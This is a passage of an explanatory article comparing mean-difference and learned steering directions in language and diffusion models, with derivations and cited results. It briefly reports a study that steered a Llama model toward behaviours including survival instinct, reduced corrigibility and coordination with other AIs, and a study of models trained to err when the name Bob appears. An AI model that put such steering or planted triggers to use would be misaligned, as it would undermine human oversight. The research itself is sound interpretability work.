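# Mean-difference and learned directions for steering neural networks, and why steering with class averages can collapse

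## How adding a vector steers a network, and where the vector comes from

Activation steering is a method for controlling a trained neural network without retraining it. While the network generates text or an image, a program adds a fixed vector to the network's internal values, which shifts the output toward a concept such as a more truthful answer, an older face, or a particular breed of dog. The obvious way to find this vector is to record what the network computes for examples with and without the concept, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. Several groups have found that this method steers language models better than more elaborate methods do. But when Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) tried it on an image model in *General and Efficient Steering of Unconditional Diffusion*, few of the pictures showed the breed they wanted, and the dogs kept standing in the same pose.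 A direction learned by a predictor produced the right breed more often and in more varied poses.

### The additive edit

The networks in question are stacks of layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer below and computes new ones. The numbers that come out of one layer for one input are that layer's activation, written h. In a language model there is one such vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word), usually several thousand numbers long. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as a running total: the token's initial embedding plus everything that the blocks up to that layer have added. Steering puts one more term into the sum:

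h′ = h + a·v

Here v is the steering vector and a is the steering strength. As Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steering leaves each layer's function unchanged but adds a·v to the output of one chosen layer, and all later layers compute from the shifted output. A negative a reverses the direction of the shift. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026), which steers an image model, a vector for "old" moves people toward an older appearance when a is positive and away from it when a is negative.

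Steering strengths are hard to compare between models because their activations differ in size. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker studied, the typical length of h was about 10 in a LLaMA model, 40 in a Qwen model and 40,000 in a Gemma model. They therefore scale the push to the length of the activation, h′ = h + a‖h‖v, where v has length one, so a = 0.1 means a push one tenth as long as the activation. This only partly solves the problem, because a = 0.1 disturbed Gemma's predictions on unrelated text about a hundred times as much as it did in the other two models, and they had to use a = 0.01 for Gemma.

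A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the prompt and the tokens so far, and the program picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes the usual practice as adding the same v at every token the model generates. This shifts the activation at the current token and also changes which earlier tokens the model uses to compute the next one, so an odd word early on can make the rest of the response odd too.

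### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. During training, a program mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise ε,

xₜ = sₜ·x₀ + nₜ·ε

where sₜ is the weight of the signal at step t and nₜ the weight of the noise, and the network learns to guess the noise from the mixture. To generate, the sampler starts from pure noise and works back through a series of steps, 100 of them in the main experiments of Wang and colleagues.

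Two quantities from this process matter for steering. One is the noise level, σₜ = nₜ/sₜ, the ratio of noise to signal at a step. In the runs that Wang and colleagues made with 256-pixel images, it falls from about 157 at the first step to about 0.01 at the last. The other is the clean-image estimate, the network's best guess at the finished picture from where it stands. If ε̂ is the network's guess at the noise, rearranging the mixture gives

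x̂₀ = (xₜ − nₜ·ε̂) / sₜ

The sampler then remixes x̂₀ and ε̂ in the proportions of the next, less noisy step and feeds the result back to the network. Wang and colleagues add no fresh randomness during sampling, so for a given steering vector, the starting noise alone determines the final image.

The edit has the same form as in a language model. At every step within a chosen range of noise levels, Wang and colleagues add the vector, scaled to the size of the activation, at one block of the network. This gives a second, steered estimate of the clean image. They move the ordinary estimate toward the steered one. In their image-class experiments, they move it well past the steered one. They use the same vector at each of those steps and for every starting noise.

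Unlike in text, a steering vector for images can push different parts of the picture in different directions. In the network that Wang and colleagues steered toward dog breeds, an activation is a grid of 8 × 8 positions with 1,024 numbers at each, and the steering vector has the same shape, so it can push the top left of the picture one way and the bottom right another. Other image models allow less variation by position. The vectors in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) add the same numbers to every token of a block's output, so the push is uniform across the picture.

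### Centroids, spread and the two classic directions

To find v, we start with inputs labelled y = 1 if they have the concept and y = 0 if they don't, and record each input's activation at the chosen layer. We can picture these activations as two clouds of points, one for each label.

The class centroid is the average activation of a class, μ₁ = E[h | y = 1] for examples with the concept and μ₀ = E[h | y = 0] for the others. Geometrically it is the centre of the cloud. The mean difference,

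δ = μ₁ − μ₀

is the arrow from one centre to the other. When the data come in matched pairs, such as one question with two opposite answers, averaging the difference within each pair gives the same arrow.

The centres leave out how the points spread around them. The within-class covariance records this:

Σ = (1 − p)·Σ₀ + p·Σ₁

where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two classes and p is the share of examples with the concept. Σ is large in the directions along which the clouds are long. In a set of dog pictures, these could be the directions of pose, lighting and background, anything that varies from one picture to the next while the breed stays the same.

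A probe is a simple predictor that detects the concept from h. A linear probe is a direction w with the score wᵀh, which measures how far h lies along w. The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the probability that a random example showing the concept scores higher than a random example from the other class. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

Which line separates the clouds best? It should hold the two centres far apart, relative to the spread of the points along it. That means making the ratio

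(wᵀδ)² / (wᵀΣw)

as large as possible. The derivation in *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) takes two steps: setting the derivative to zero shows that Σw has to be a multiple of δ, and multiplying by the inverse of Σ then gives the Fisher discriminant,

w = Σ⁻¹δ

This is the arrow between the centres, tilted away from the directions in which the clouds are long. If the clouds are round, it points the same way as the mean difference.

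The mean difference and the Fisher discriminant can point in different directions. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the class centres differ by 4 units on the first coordinate and 2 on the second, and that each class has a variance of 16 on the first and 1 on the second. The mean difference is (4, 2), which gives the first coordinate twice the weight of the second. The Fisher discriminant is (4/16, 2/1) = (0.25, 2), which gives the second coordinate eight times the weight of the first. If both classes are normally distributed, scoring points along the mean difference gives an AUROC of 0.81, and scoring them along the Fisher discriminant gives 0.94. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in real activations, where the two classes overlap considerably along the mean difference although a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

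These results concern detection. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than the Fisher discriminant, but moving h along the Fisher direction may not move the model's output toward the concept. In the toy case, the Fisher direction has only a small component along the coordinate on which the two classes differ most. Whether that helps or hurts steering is an empirical question, and much of the dispute is about it.

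Researchers rarely compute Σ⁻¹δ in exactly this form. There are usually fewer examples than dimensions, so the estimated Σ has no inverse, and Sadeghi and Becker add a multiple of the identity matrix to it before inverting. The larger the multiple, the closer the resulting direction is to the plain mean difference. More often, researchers train a probe by logistic regression and use its weights as v. With unlimited Gaussian data of equal covariance, this would recover the Fisher direction, but with little data it can give a different one. Fan and colleagues, for example, fit their probes on fifty positive and fifty negative texts per concept, in activations with thousands of dimensions.

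There is also a variant of the mean difference to clear out of the way. Wang and colleagues subtract the average over all images from the class centroid, where most language-model studies subtract the average over the examples without the concept. The two vectors point the same way. The overall mean is a mixture of the two centroids, μ = p·μ₁ + (1 − p)·μ₀, and so

μ₁ − μ = (1 − p)·(μ₁ − μ₀) = (1 − p)·δ

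The variant changes only the vector's length. It is 0.1% shorter for a class that makes up one thousandth of the images, and would be 13% shorter for 1,300 target images among 8,900 others, the mix that Wang and colleagues used to learn their ImageNet directions. Adjusting the steering strength compensates for either difference, so the choice of subtraction cannot explain why the averages did badly in their experiment.

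### Collapse, and how to measure it

Steering can miss, leaving a good text or picture that does not show the concept, or it can wreck the output, so that sentences stop making sense or the image breaks up. Fan and colleagues sorted 1.4 million steered texts from three small language models into misses, wrecks and successes. As the strength rose, misses became steadily rarer and wrecks more common, and the success rate climbed and then fell. The strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and less between prompts. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) searches for a separate strength for each input, because any single value is likely to be too weak for some inputs and to push others into degenerate text.

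Collapse is a separate fault, in which steered outputs become nearly alike in features that the target concept leaves free. For example, if the target is a dog breed and every steered picture shows the dog standing in profile, the outputs have collapsed, because the breed doesn't determine the pose. If the target were "a standing dog", the shared standing pose would be correct. Each picture may be sharp and correct on its own, so a judge who scores outputs one at a time can't detect collapse. Most judging in language-model work is done this way. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to grade each text for how clearly it expresses the concept, how fluent it is and whether it answers the instruction. This scheme catches misses and wrecks well, but it would give full marks to a hundred near-copies of one good answer.

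Something like collapse occurs in text. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) measured the variety of whole sets of steered outputs by how well they compress, since similar texts compress better together. Variety fell as steering strength rose in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, with correlations as low as −0.93, but rose in the eighth, on sycophancy. Variety across a set fell more severely than variety of wording within single texts. Coherence also fell with strength, so some of the lost variety may come from the text breaking down. Images that each look fine but are all identical would be clearer evidence of collapse.

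The common measures for images detect these faults to different degrees. Target accuracy is the share of outputs that a separate classifier assigns to the target class. It detects misses but not collapse, since a model that drew one perfect dog 256 times would score 100%. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares the statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of an image-recognition network, and lower is better. It gets worse both when images look wrong and when they lack variety, so it is useful as an overall grade but doesn't show which problem is responsible. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) criticized FID for this and proposed measuring precision and recall separately. In the version from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), precision is the share of generated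 images that look realistic, and recall is the share of the real data distribution that the generated images cover. Of these measures, recall comes closest to detecting collapse, provided that the features it uses capture whatever has collapsed. If they hardly distinguish a sitting dog from a standing one, recall will miss a repeated pose.

### Three positions

Researchers have drawn three different conclusions about which vector to add. Im and Li favour the mean difference. They prove that adding it moves examples without the concept closer, on average, to their counterparts with the concept than adding any other fixed vector would. It also performed best in most of their tests on language models.

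Wang and colleagues favour a learned direction, which they get from a predictor called a Recursive Feature Machine. They refit this predictor several times, each time putting more weight on the input directions that most affected the previous fit's predictions.

Other methods don't rely on one fixed direction. Among the 23 methods and baselines that Yang and colleagues compare, some vary the steering strength from token to token, and some compute a new direction from the current activation.

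## The case for the mean difference

Steering is meant to turn an activation without a concept into one that has it, so the natural vector to add is the change that the concept makes. Im and Li study this with examples that each have one prompt and two responses, one showing the wanted behaviour and one showing its opposite. The network's activation is h⁺ for the first response and h⁻ for the second.

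### One vector between every pair

In the ideal case, the same vector v* separates every pair:

h⁺ = h⁻ + v*

Adding v* would then turn every negative example into exactly its positive partner, so a good method should recover v* from the data. Averaging h⁺ − h⁻ over the pairs does this because every term is v*, but other common methods can fail to recover v* even in this case.

One of them uses the top principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most once their average is subtracted. In the ideal case every difference equals v*, so subtracting the average leaves nothing and the component is undefined. In real data each difference is v* plus its own deviation, and the top component is the direction in which these deviations are largest. That direction has no necessary relation to v* and can be almost orthogonal to it. Im and Li saw this when they plotted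 activations for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it. The two classes differed along a direction nearly orthogonal to the top component.

A classifier comes closer. If gradient descent starts from w = 0, the first step gives w = (η/4)·δ, where η is the learning rate, so w points in the direction of the mean difference. Later steps can turn w away from v*, especially with few examples, and with plenty of Gaussian data they lead to the Fisher discriminant. The length of w is also a problem, because it depends on the training and not on how far apart the classes are. The usual remedy is to rescale w to the standard deviation of the activations along it, but this may not match the length of v*. In Im and Li's illustration, the classifier's direction was about right, but the vector was much too short.

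Real pairs don't all differ by the same vector, so Im and Li look for the v that leaves the smallest average squared error:

E‖h⁺ − (h⁻ + v)‖²

The gradient with respect to v is 2v − 2E[h⁺ − h⁻]. It is zero only at v = δ, and since the objective is convex, this is the minimum. This is the familiar fact that the average is the constant with the smallest squared error, and it requires only that the class averages are finite. But the error here is a distance between activations, so finding out whether the model's output changes as intended takes an experiment.

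### Im and Li's experiments

Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model toward seven behaviours, always at the same layer. They first tested the vectors on multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the behaviour and one its opposite, after using separate validation questions to choose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 for each vector. They then asked for free-form answers, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted, and had GPT-4 rate how strongly each answer showed the target behaviour from 0 to 10.

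| Behaviour | Mean difference: probability of target answer | Classifier | Top component of differences | Mean difference: rating gap in free text | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 69% | 42% | 47% | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 86% | 79% | 64% | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing | 65% | 54% | 51% | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 88% | 79% | 64% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Self-awareness | 65% | 40% | 36% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
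| Survival instinct | 62% | 43% | 55% | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 64% | 56% | 54% | 0.44 | 2.52 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the mean difference performed best for all seven behaviours, averaging 71%, compared with 56% for the classifier and 53% for the top component. It also worked best when subtracted, lowering the probability of the target answer to 23% on average, compared with 33% for the classifier's vector.

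The free-text results are more mixed. The mean difference did better on four behaviours, three of them by less than a point, and the classifier did better on the other three. The classifier's leads were larger, especially on corrigibility, and its average rating gap was 1.65, compared with 1.09 for the mean difference.

Vector length also complicates the multiple-choice comparison. Im and Li note that the classifier's vector was much shorter than the mean difference, and they attribute its weaker effect to this. Because multipliers were capped at 3, the classifier's vector may never have reached its best strength. Some of the mean difference's lead could therefore come from its length rather than its direction.

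Im and Li also report a drawback. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for every behaviour, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The classifier's vector raised it by 1 to 12 points. They attribute the drop to the objective, which fits the mean difference to move negative examples to positive ones without accounting for its effect on examples that are already positive. The mean difference still had the best overall scores because it gained so much on the other questions.

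### Filters and patterns

A second argument for the mean difference comes from brain research, where neuroscientists train classifiers on recordings from many sensors. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke et al., 2013) showed that a sensor can get a large weight even if it doesn't pick up the brain process in question, so reading the weight as a sign that it does is a mistake. Suppose that one sensor records a signal plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, which gives weights of (1, −1). The second sensor contains none of the signal, but it gets as much weight as the first because its reading is needed to cancel the noise.

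A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal, and a pattern is the way the signal shows up in the data. In the heartbeat example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), because a stronger signal changes only the first reading. For two classes with the same covariance, the Fisher discriminant is the filter and the mean difference is the pattern.

The two are linked by the total covariance C, which records how activations vary over all examples, whatever their class. Part of this variation is the spread within classes, Σ. The rest comes from the gap between the centroids. The centroid of the positive class lies at (1 − p)·δ from the overall mean and has weight p, and the other lies at −p·δ and has weight 1 − p. Together they contribute p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) times δδᵀ, so

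C = Σ + p(1 − p)·δδᵀ

Now we multiply C by the Fisher discriminant:

C·Σ⁻¹δ = δ + p(1 − p)·δ·(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) = [1 + p(1 − p)·δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]·δ

The bracket is a positive number, so the result points along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker use this identity to explain why probing and steering might need different directions. For any probe w, the vector C·w gives the covariance of each activation coordinate with the probe's score. When the best probe's score rises, the activations on average move along δ, even though the probe points along Σ⁻¹δ.

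In an example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have their centres at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the centres differ only on the first channel. Within each class the variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance between the channels is −0.30. The Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1, 2), so it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, even though the second channel alone has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class label. The discriminant's score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. When the classes are of equal size, multiplying (1, 2) by the total covariance gives (2.67, 0), which points in the direction of the mean difference.

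On this view, steering should follow the pattern because it changes the data. Adding a multiple of (1, 2) would mostly change the second channel, which doesn't differ between the classes, and would produce combinations of values that the network rarely sees.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested a related idea on a language model. They fitted linear probes by least squares with a penalty λ on large weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

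w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance of the activation with the target along that direction, s² is the variance and n the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny chance covariance. With a very large penalty, the weights become proportional to c, and for a yes-or-no label this is the mean difference again.

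They tried this on the birth years of 8,000 people in Llama-2-7B. To test a probe, they replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to the second person's. The unpenalised probe predicted birth years best, but swapping along it left a squared error of 13.7, the same as making no swap. The best penalised probe reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained directly for the swap. This supports the distinction between filters and patterns, but only partly supports the mean difference, because the error rose again once the penalty passed its best value. Sadeghi and Becker likewise found that steering works best along directions closer to the mean difference than the best probe is, though not always along the mean difference itself.

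### A guarantee for an unknown readout

The argument from patterns leaves out the later layers of the network, which also read the activation and may use a filter of their own. If they detect the concept by computing βᵀh, then among pushes of a given length, the one along β raises βᵀh the most, whatever the pattern is. Haufe and colleagues were interpreting recordings, so they had no later layers to consider.

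Nora Belrose addressed this in 2023 on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group. The argument treats β as unknown. It assumes only that the model's own reading of the concept is linear and predicts our labels better than always guessing the same value. The labels can be noisy, or the model can use a slightly different concept from ours, as long as these assumptions hold.

It follows that βᵀδ > 0. Suppose instead that the reading were no higher on average for positive examples than for negative ones. With the usual convex losses, replacing each score by its class average can't increase the expected loss. Replacing both class averages by the overall average can't increase it either, since that never lowers the positives' scores or raises the negatives'. A constant guess would then do at least as well as β, which contradicts the assumption that β does better.

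So pushing along δ always raises the reading. No other direction has this guarantee. If u has any component at right angles to δ, some β satisfies the assumption but opposes that component so strongly that pushing along u lowers the reading. In the two-channel example, δ is (3, 0) and the Fisher discriminant is (1, 2). If the later layers read the first channel minus the second, β = (1, −1), then adding (3, 0) raises the reading by 3, but adding (1, 2) lowers it by 1.

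The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size. If the later layers read the activation with β = (1, 2), a unit push along the Fisher discriminant would raise the reading by about 2.2, while a unit push along the mean difference would raise it by only 1. The worst case is also taken over every readout that beats a constant guess, and a trained network may use only a few of these. Belrose's result therefore makes the mean difference a safe choice when we know nothing about β, but someone who can estimate β may do better.

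### Earlier comparisons on truthfulness

The preference for the mean difference began with experiments, before most of this theory. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each attention head (a component that carries information between tokens), picked the heads whose probes best detected true answers, and shifted the activations of those heads while the model wrote. They scored the model by multiplying its share of truthful answers by its share of informative ones, so that it couldn't score well by answering "I have no comment" every time.

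The unsteered model scored 30.5%. Steering along random directions raised that to 31.2%, along the probes' weights to 34.8%, and along the mean difference to 42.3%. Each direction was tested at its own best strength, which is fairer than using one strength for all. But the mean difference also disturbed the model more. Its predictions on ordinary web text diverged from the unsteered model's by 0.27, against 0.06 for the probe weights, so the comparison doesn't show which direction would score higher if both disturbed the model equally. Li and colleagues concluded that the direction most correlated with truth might not be the one that causes truthful text.

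Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether a truth direction learned on one topic would work on another. They learned directions from simple true and false statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, then used them to steer two LLaMA-2 models while the models judged statements about the meaning of Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it gave to true ones, or the reverse.

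With directions from the city statements, the mean difference scored 0.77 at making the 13-billion-parameter model accept false statements, while the weights of a logistic-regression probe scored 0.13. The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate as detectors. Across all the truth datasets, the mean difference scored higher in seven of eight conditions, but most of the large gaps were in the smaller model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the mean difference scored 0.58 at making the model accept false statements and the logistic-regression probe scored 0.55. The logistic-regression probe did better at making that model reject true statements, scoring 0.99 against 0.89.

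Marks and Tegmark attribute the probe's failures to interference. If the activations also encode another feature along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel that feature. The mean difference does not tilt this way as long as the other feature is equally common among the true and the false statements. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, found that the mean difference also works well as a detector when the test data differ from the training data. They tested it on models they had trained to make mistakes in mathematics whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt.

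### Averaged vectors in an image model

Averages can work in image models too. In *CASteer*, Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) used them to keep unwanted content out of pictures from Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text prompts. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "A picture of a man, baroque style" and "A picture of a man", and generated images from both. During generation they recorded the outputs of the cross-attention layers, where information from the prompt enters the image. They averaged these outputs over all image positions and all pairs, separately for prompts with and without the concept, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a separate vector for each layer and denoising step. They used 50 pairs for a concrete concept such as Snoopy and 210 for an abstract one such as nudity.

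To remove a concept, they scale the push to how much of it is already there. With v scaled to length one, the edit at each position is

h′ = h − 2·(vᵀh)·v

and they apply it only where vᵀh is positive. An image region without the concept stays nearly as it was, and where the concept is present, the edit reverses the component of h along v and leaves its length unchanged.

On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in pictures from the unsteered model and 7 in pictures from the steered one. The best competing method left 18. On a standard set of everyday captions, image quality as measured by FID was slightly better with steering (13.02) than without it (14.04). When Gaintseva and colleagues removed the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, the share of images in which GPT-4o recognised that style fell from 80% to 5%, while recognition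 of other artists' styles fell only from 83% to 81%.

The averages clearly captured the concepts. But these experiments remove something from a picture, and the text prompt still determines the rest. Gaintseva and colleagues also describe adding concepts in the version they presented at a 2026 conference, but we can't tell from the removal results whether a vector that adds a dog would keep producing the same dog. Their vector also has the same direction everywhere in the picture because they average over positions, unlike the dog-breed vectors of Wang and colleagues.

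### Everything else that differs

The case for the mean difference assumes that the two sets of examples differ in the concept alone. Take any feature that later layers read as βᵀh, whether or not it has anything to do with the concept. Adding δ changes this reading by

βᵀδ = βᵀμ₁ − βᵀμ₀

which is the gap between the feature's averages in the two sets. If the sets match in everything except the concept, only the concept moves. If one set also has longer sentences or darker backgrounds, the same push moves those as well. Belrose's guarantee applies to these features too, since a readout for sentence length that helps to predict the label meets the same assumption.

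A high steering score doesn't prove that a vector contains only the intended concept. Marks and Tegmark computed a mean difference from text unrelated to facts, in which the last word was either the most likely one or the hundredth most likely. This direction was a poor detector of truth on many datasets. Yet adding it made the smaller model treat false statements about Spanish words as true with a score of 0.70, almost as high as the 0.77 for the direction from the city statements. They suspect this is because the true statements in that test were nearly always the more probable ones too.

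Pairing examples helps only to the extent that it balances the other features between the classes. Im and Li's theorem holds for any pairing, because δ depends only on the class averages. In their multiple-choice data, for example, each prompt ends in the letter of an answer. If the wanted answer were usually A, the mean difference would also push the model toward the letter A.

CASteer keeps such differences small by using matched prompts that differ in only a few words. Wang and colleagues had no matched pictures, and photographs of a breed can differ from other photographs in framing, setting and posture as well as in the animal shown.

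## The case for directions learned by Recursive Feature Machines

An average keeps everything that the pictures of a breed have in common, including a shared pose. A predictor trained to recognise the breed can give the pose little weight if the pose doesn't help to distinguish the breed. A Recursive Feature Machine, or RFM, is a predictor that also shows which directions in the activation its output depends on, and the strongest of these can serve as a steering vector. Mikhail Belkin of UC San Diego and Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan of MIT led the group that introduced RFMs in 2024. Belkin also co-wrote the main studies that use RFMs to steer language and image models, so much of the evidence for the method comes from its inventors.

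### The algorithm

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use RFMs on language models, and Wang and colleagues use them on image models. The input is a set of activations h₁, …, hₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ. A matrix M determines the distance between two activations:

d(h, h′) = √[(h − h′)ᵀM(h − h′)]

M starts as the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary distance. The Laplace kernel converts distance into similarity:

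K(h, h′) = exp(−d(h, h′)/L)

Identical activations have a similarity of 1, and the bandwidth L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kernel ridge regression then predicts the label of an activation from its similarity to each training example:

f(h) = Σᵢ αᵢ·K(h, hᵢ), where α = (K + λI)⁻¹y

In the formula for α, K is the table of similarities among all the training examples. The penalty λ keeps the predictor from fitting every label exactly.

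The next step is to compute the gradient ∇f(hᵢ) at each example, which is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest from there. Multiplying each gradient by its own transpose and averaging over the examples gives the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

M_new = (1/n)·Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ)∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

For a direction u of length one, uᵀM_new·u is the average squared slope of the prediction along u, and it is zero if the prediction doesn't change along u. The AGOP, M_new, then replaces M, and the program builds a new kernel and fits again. Two activations that differ only in directions that hardly affected the last fit are very close under the new kernel, so the new predictor gives them nearly the same score. Wang and colleagues run five rounds.

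The steering vector is the top eigenvector u of the final AGOP, the direction along which the prediction is steepest on average. Since −u is an equally valid eigenvector and the wrong sign would push the output away from the concept, Wang and colleagues pick the sign for which the projections uᵀhᵢ correlate positively with the labels.

Differentiating the kernel shows how this vector relates to the mean difference. The gradient at an example h is a sum over the other examples:

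∇f(h) = (1/L)·Σᵢ αᵢ·[K(h, hᵢ)/d(h, hᵢ)]·M(hᵢ − h)

In the first round, M is the identity, so each gradient is a weighted sum of vectors from h to the other examples. The mean difference is also a weighted sum of examples, but it gives every member of a class the same weight. In an RFM, the weights come from the fit, and when two examples have equal αᵢ, the one closer to h has the larger weight.

### When the matrix is too large

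Each image activation in Wang and colleagues' work has 8 × 8 × 1,024 = 65,536 numbers, so the AGOP would have 4.3 billion entries and take up about 17 gigabytes in single precision. But they learn each ImageNet direction from only 10,200 images. The AGOP averages one outer product per image, so it has at most 10,200 nonzero eigenvalues.

They use this to work with a much smaller matrix. If the gradients are the rows of a matrix G, the AGOP is GᵀG/n, with one row and column for each number in the activation. The matrix GGᵀ/n has one row and column for each image, which makes 104 million entries. Suppose q is an eigenvector of this small matrix with eigenvalue ρ. Then Gᵀq is an eigenvector of the AGOP with the same eigenvalue:

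(GᵀG/n)·Gᵀq = Gᵀ·(GGᵀ/n)·q = ρ·Gᵀq

If q has length one, so does Gᵀq/√(nρ). The shortcut is exact for every eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue. It omits only directions perpendicular to all the gradients, along which the prediction has no slope at any training example.

### Two Gaussian classes

In the simplest case we can work out what an RFM should find. Suppose both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ and are equally common. The log-odds are the logarithm of how much more likely an activation is to come from the class with the concept than from the other:

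ℓ(h) = −½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀)

Both terms contain hᵀΣ⁻¹h, with opposite signs, so it cancels and leaves a linear function:

ℓ(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹·[h − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2]

The gradient of the log-odds is Σ⁻¹δ at every point, so the AGOP is the rank-one matrix (Σ⁻¹δ)(Σ⁻¹δ)ᵀ, whose top eigenvector is the Fisher discriminant. Unequal class frequencies add a constant to the log-odds, which doesn't change the gradient.

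In the earlier example with centres 4 and 2 units apart and variances of 16 and 1, the gradient is (0.25, 2) everywhere, so the AGOP has rows (0.0625, 0.5) and (0.5, 4). With this as the new M, a step of one unit covers a distance of 0.25 along the first coordinate and 2 along the second. The next kernel would therefore be eight times as sensitive to the second coordinate, although the class centres are further apart on the first.

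Wang and colleagues prove this result for the ideal log-odds, whereas an RFM fits the labels by least squares. In the ideal case, both give the same direction. The best least-squares prediction of a 0-or-1 label is the probability of the concept, P = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ), whose gradient is P(1 − P)·Σ⁻¹δ. The factor P(1 − P) changes the gradient's length from point to point but not its direction.

This explains why an RFM might give a different vector from the mean difference, but not why one would prefer an RFM to a linear probe, which would find the same direction with less work. The assumption of equal covariance is also doubtful for their images, because one class shows a single kind of thing and the other shows many other things, which probably vary more.

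A good predictor does not discard every unwanted feature either. Wang and colleagues note that a direction for blond hair can also encode gender, because 97% of the blond people in the face pictures they use are women. Similarly, if nearly all photographs of a breed showed a standing dog and few other photographs did, standing would help predict the breed, and a learned direction could include it.

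### What a nonlinear predictor can add

When the two covariances differ, the gradient of the log-odds depends on where we are:

∇ℓ(h) = Σ₀⁻¹(h − μ₀) − Σ₁⁻¹(h − μ₁)

No single direction then contains all the information about the class, and the AGOP generally has several nonzero eigenvalues. Beaglehole and colleagues expect RFMs to help most when the label depends on several directions or on a nonlinear function of one.

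In an extreme case, the examples with the concept form two equal clusters, at +3 and −3 on the first coordinate, and the examples without it lie around zero. The two classes have the same average, so the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant are zero, and a linear probe does no better than chance. A kernel predictor can easily separate the classes. Its gradient points outward on both sides, so the average gradient is zero, but squaring removes the sign and the AGOP picks out the first coordinate.

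This vector is a problem for steering, though, because the projections have no correlation with the label, so the rule for choosing the sign can't be applied. Pushing right would move an activation at zero into the cluster at +3, but it would also move one at −3 out of its cluster and toward zero. An RFM can detect that the coordinate matters, but no fixed push along it works for every example.

Using only one eigenvector also loses some of what a nonlinear fit finds. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues save the top 50 eigenvectors for each class but steer with just the first. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they fix the signs of the top three eigenvectors, weight each by its eigenvalue, and add them together, which still gives one fixed vector.

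Some theory covers the nonlinear case. In *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) study targets that depend on only r combinations of the d inputs, where r is much smaller than d. They fit kernel ridge regression once and compute the AGOP. Under their assumptions, its top r eigenvectors recover the space spanned by those combinations, even if the predictions still have large errors. This supports the idea behind repeated fitting, because a poor first predictor can indicate which directions the next one should use.

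The number of examples this takes depends on the target. If the target's degree-p part involves all the relevant combinations, slightly more than dᵖ examples are enough. Even for p = 1, that is more examples than dimensions. Wang and colleagues have fewer than one example for every six dimensions, and Beaglehole and colleagues use as few as 64 prompts for a concept, so the theorem doesn't cover these experiments. RFMs may still work there if the activations vary mainly in a few directions, but showing this would require a different argument.

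### What repeated fitting does in the linear case

Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, analyse what happens from round to round. They replace the kernel predictor with a linear one, F·h, which can have several outputs. Its gradients are the same everywhere, so its AGOP is FᵀF. After each ridge fit they compute a new matrix of feature weights,

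B = (FᵀF + κI)^¼

where κ is a small constant that keeps every weight above zero. The next fit uses B·h as its input, so it can use a direction with a large weight at a lower penalty.

They show that this procedure is the same as a known method called iteratively reweighted least squares, and that on any fixed dataset it converges to the F that minimises

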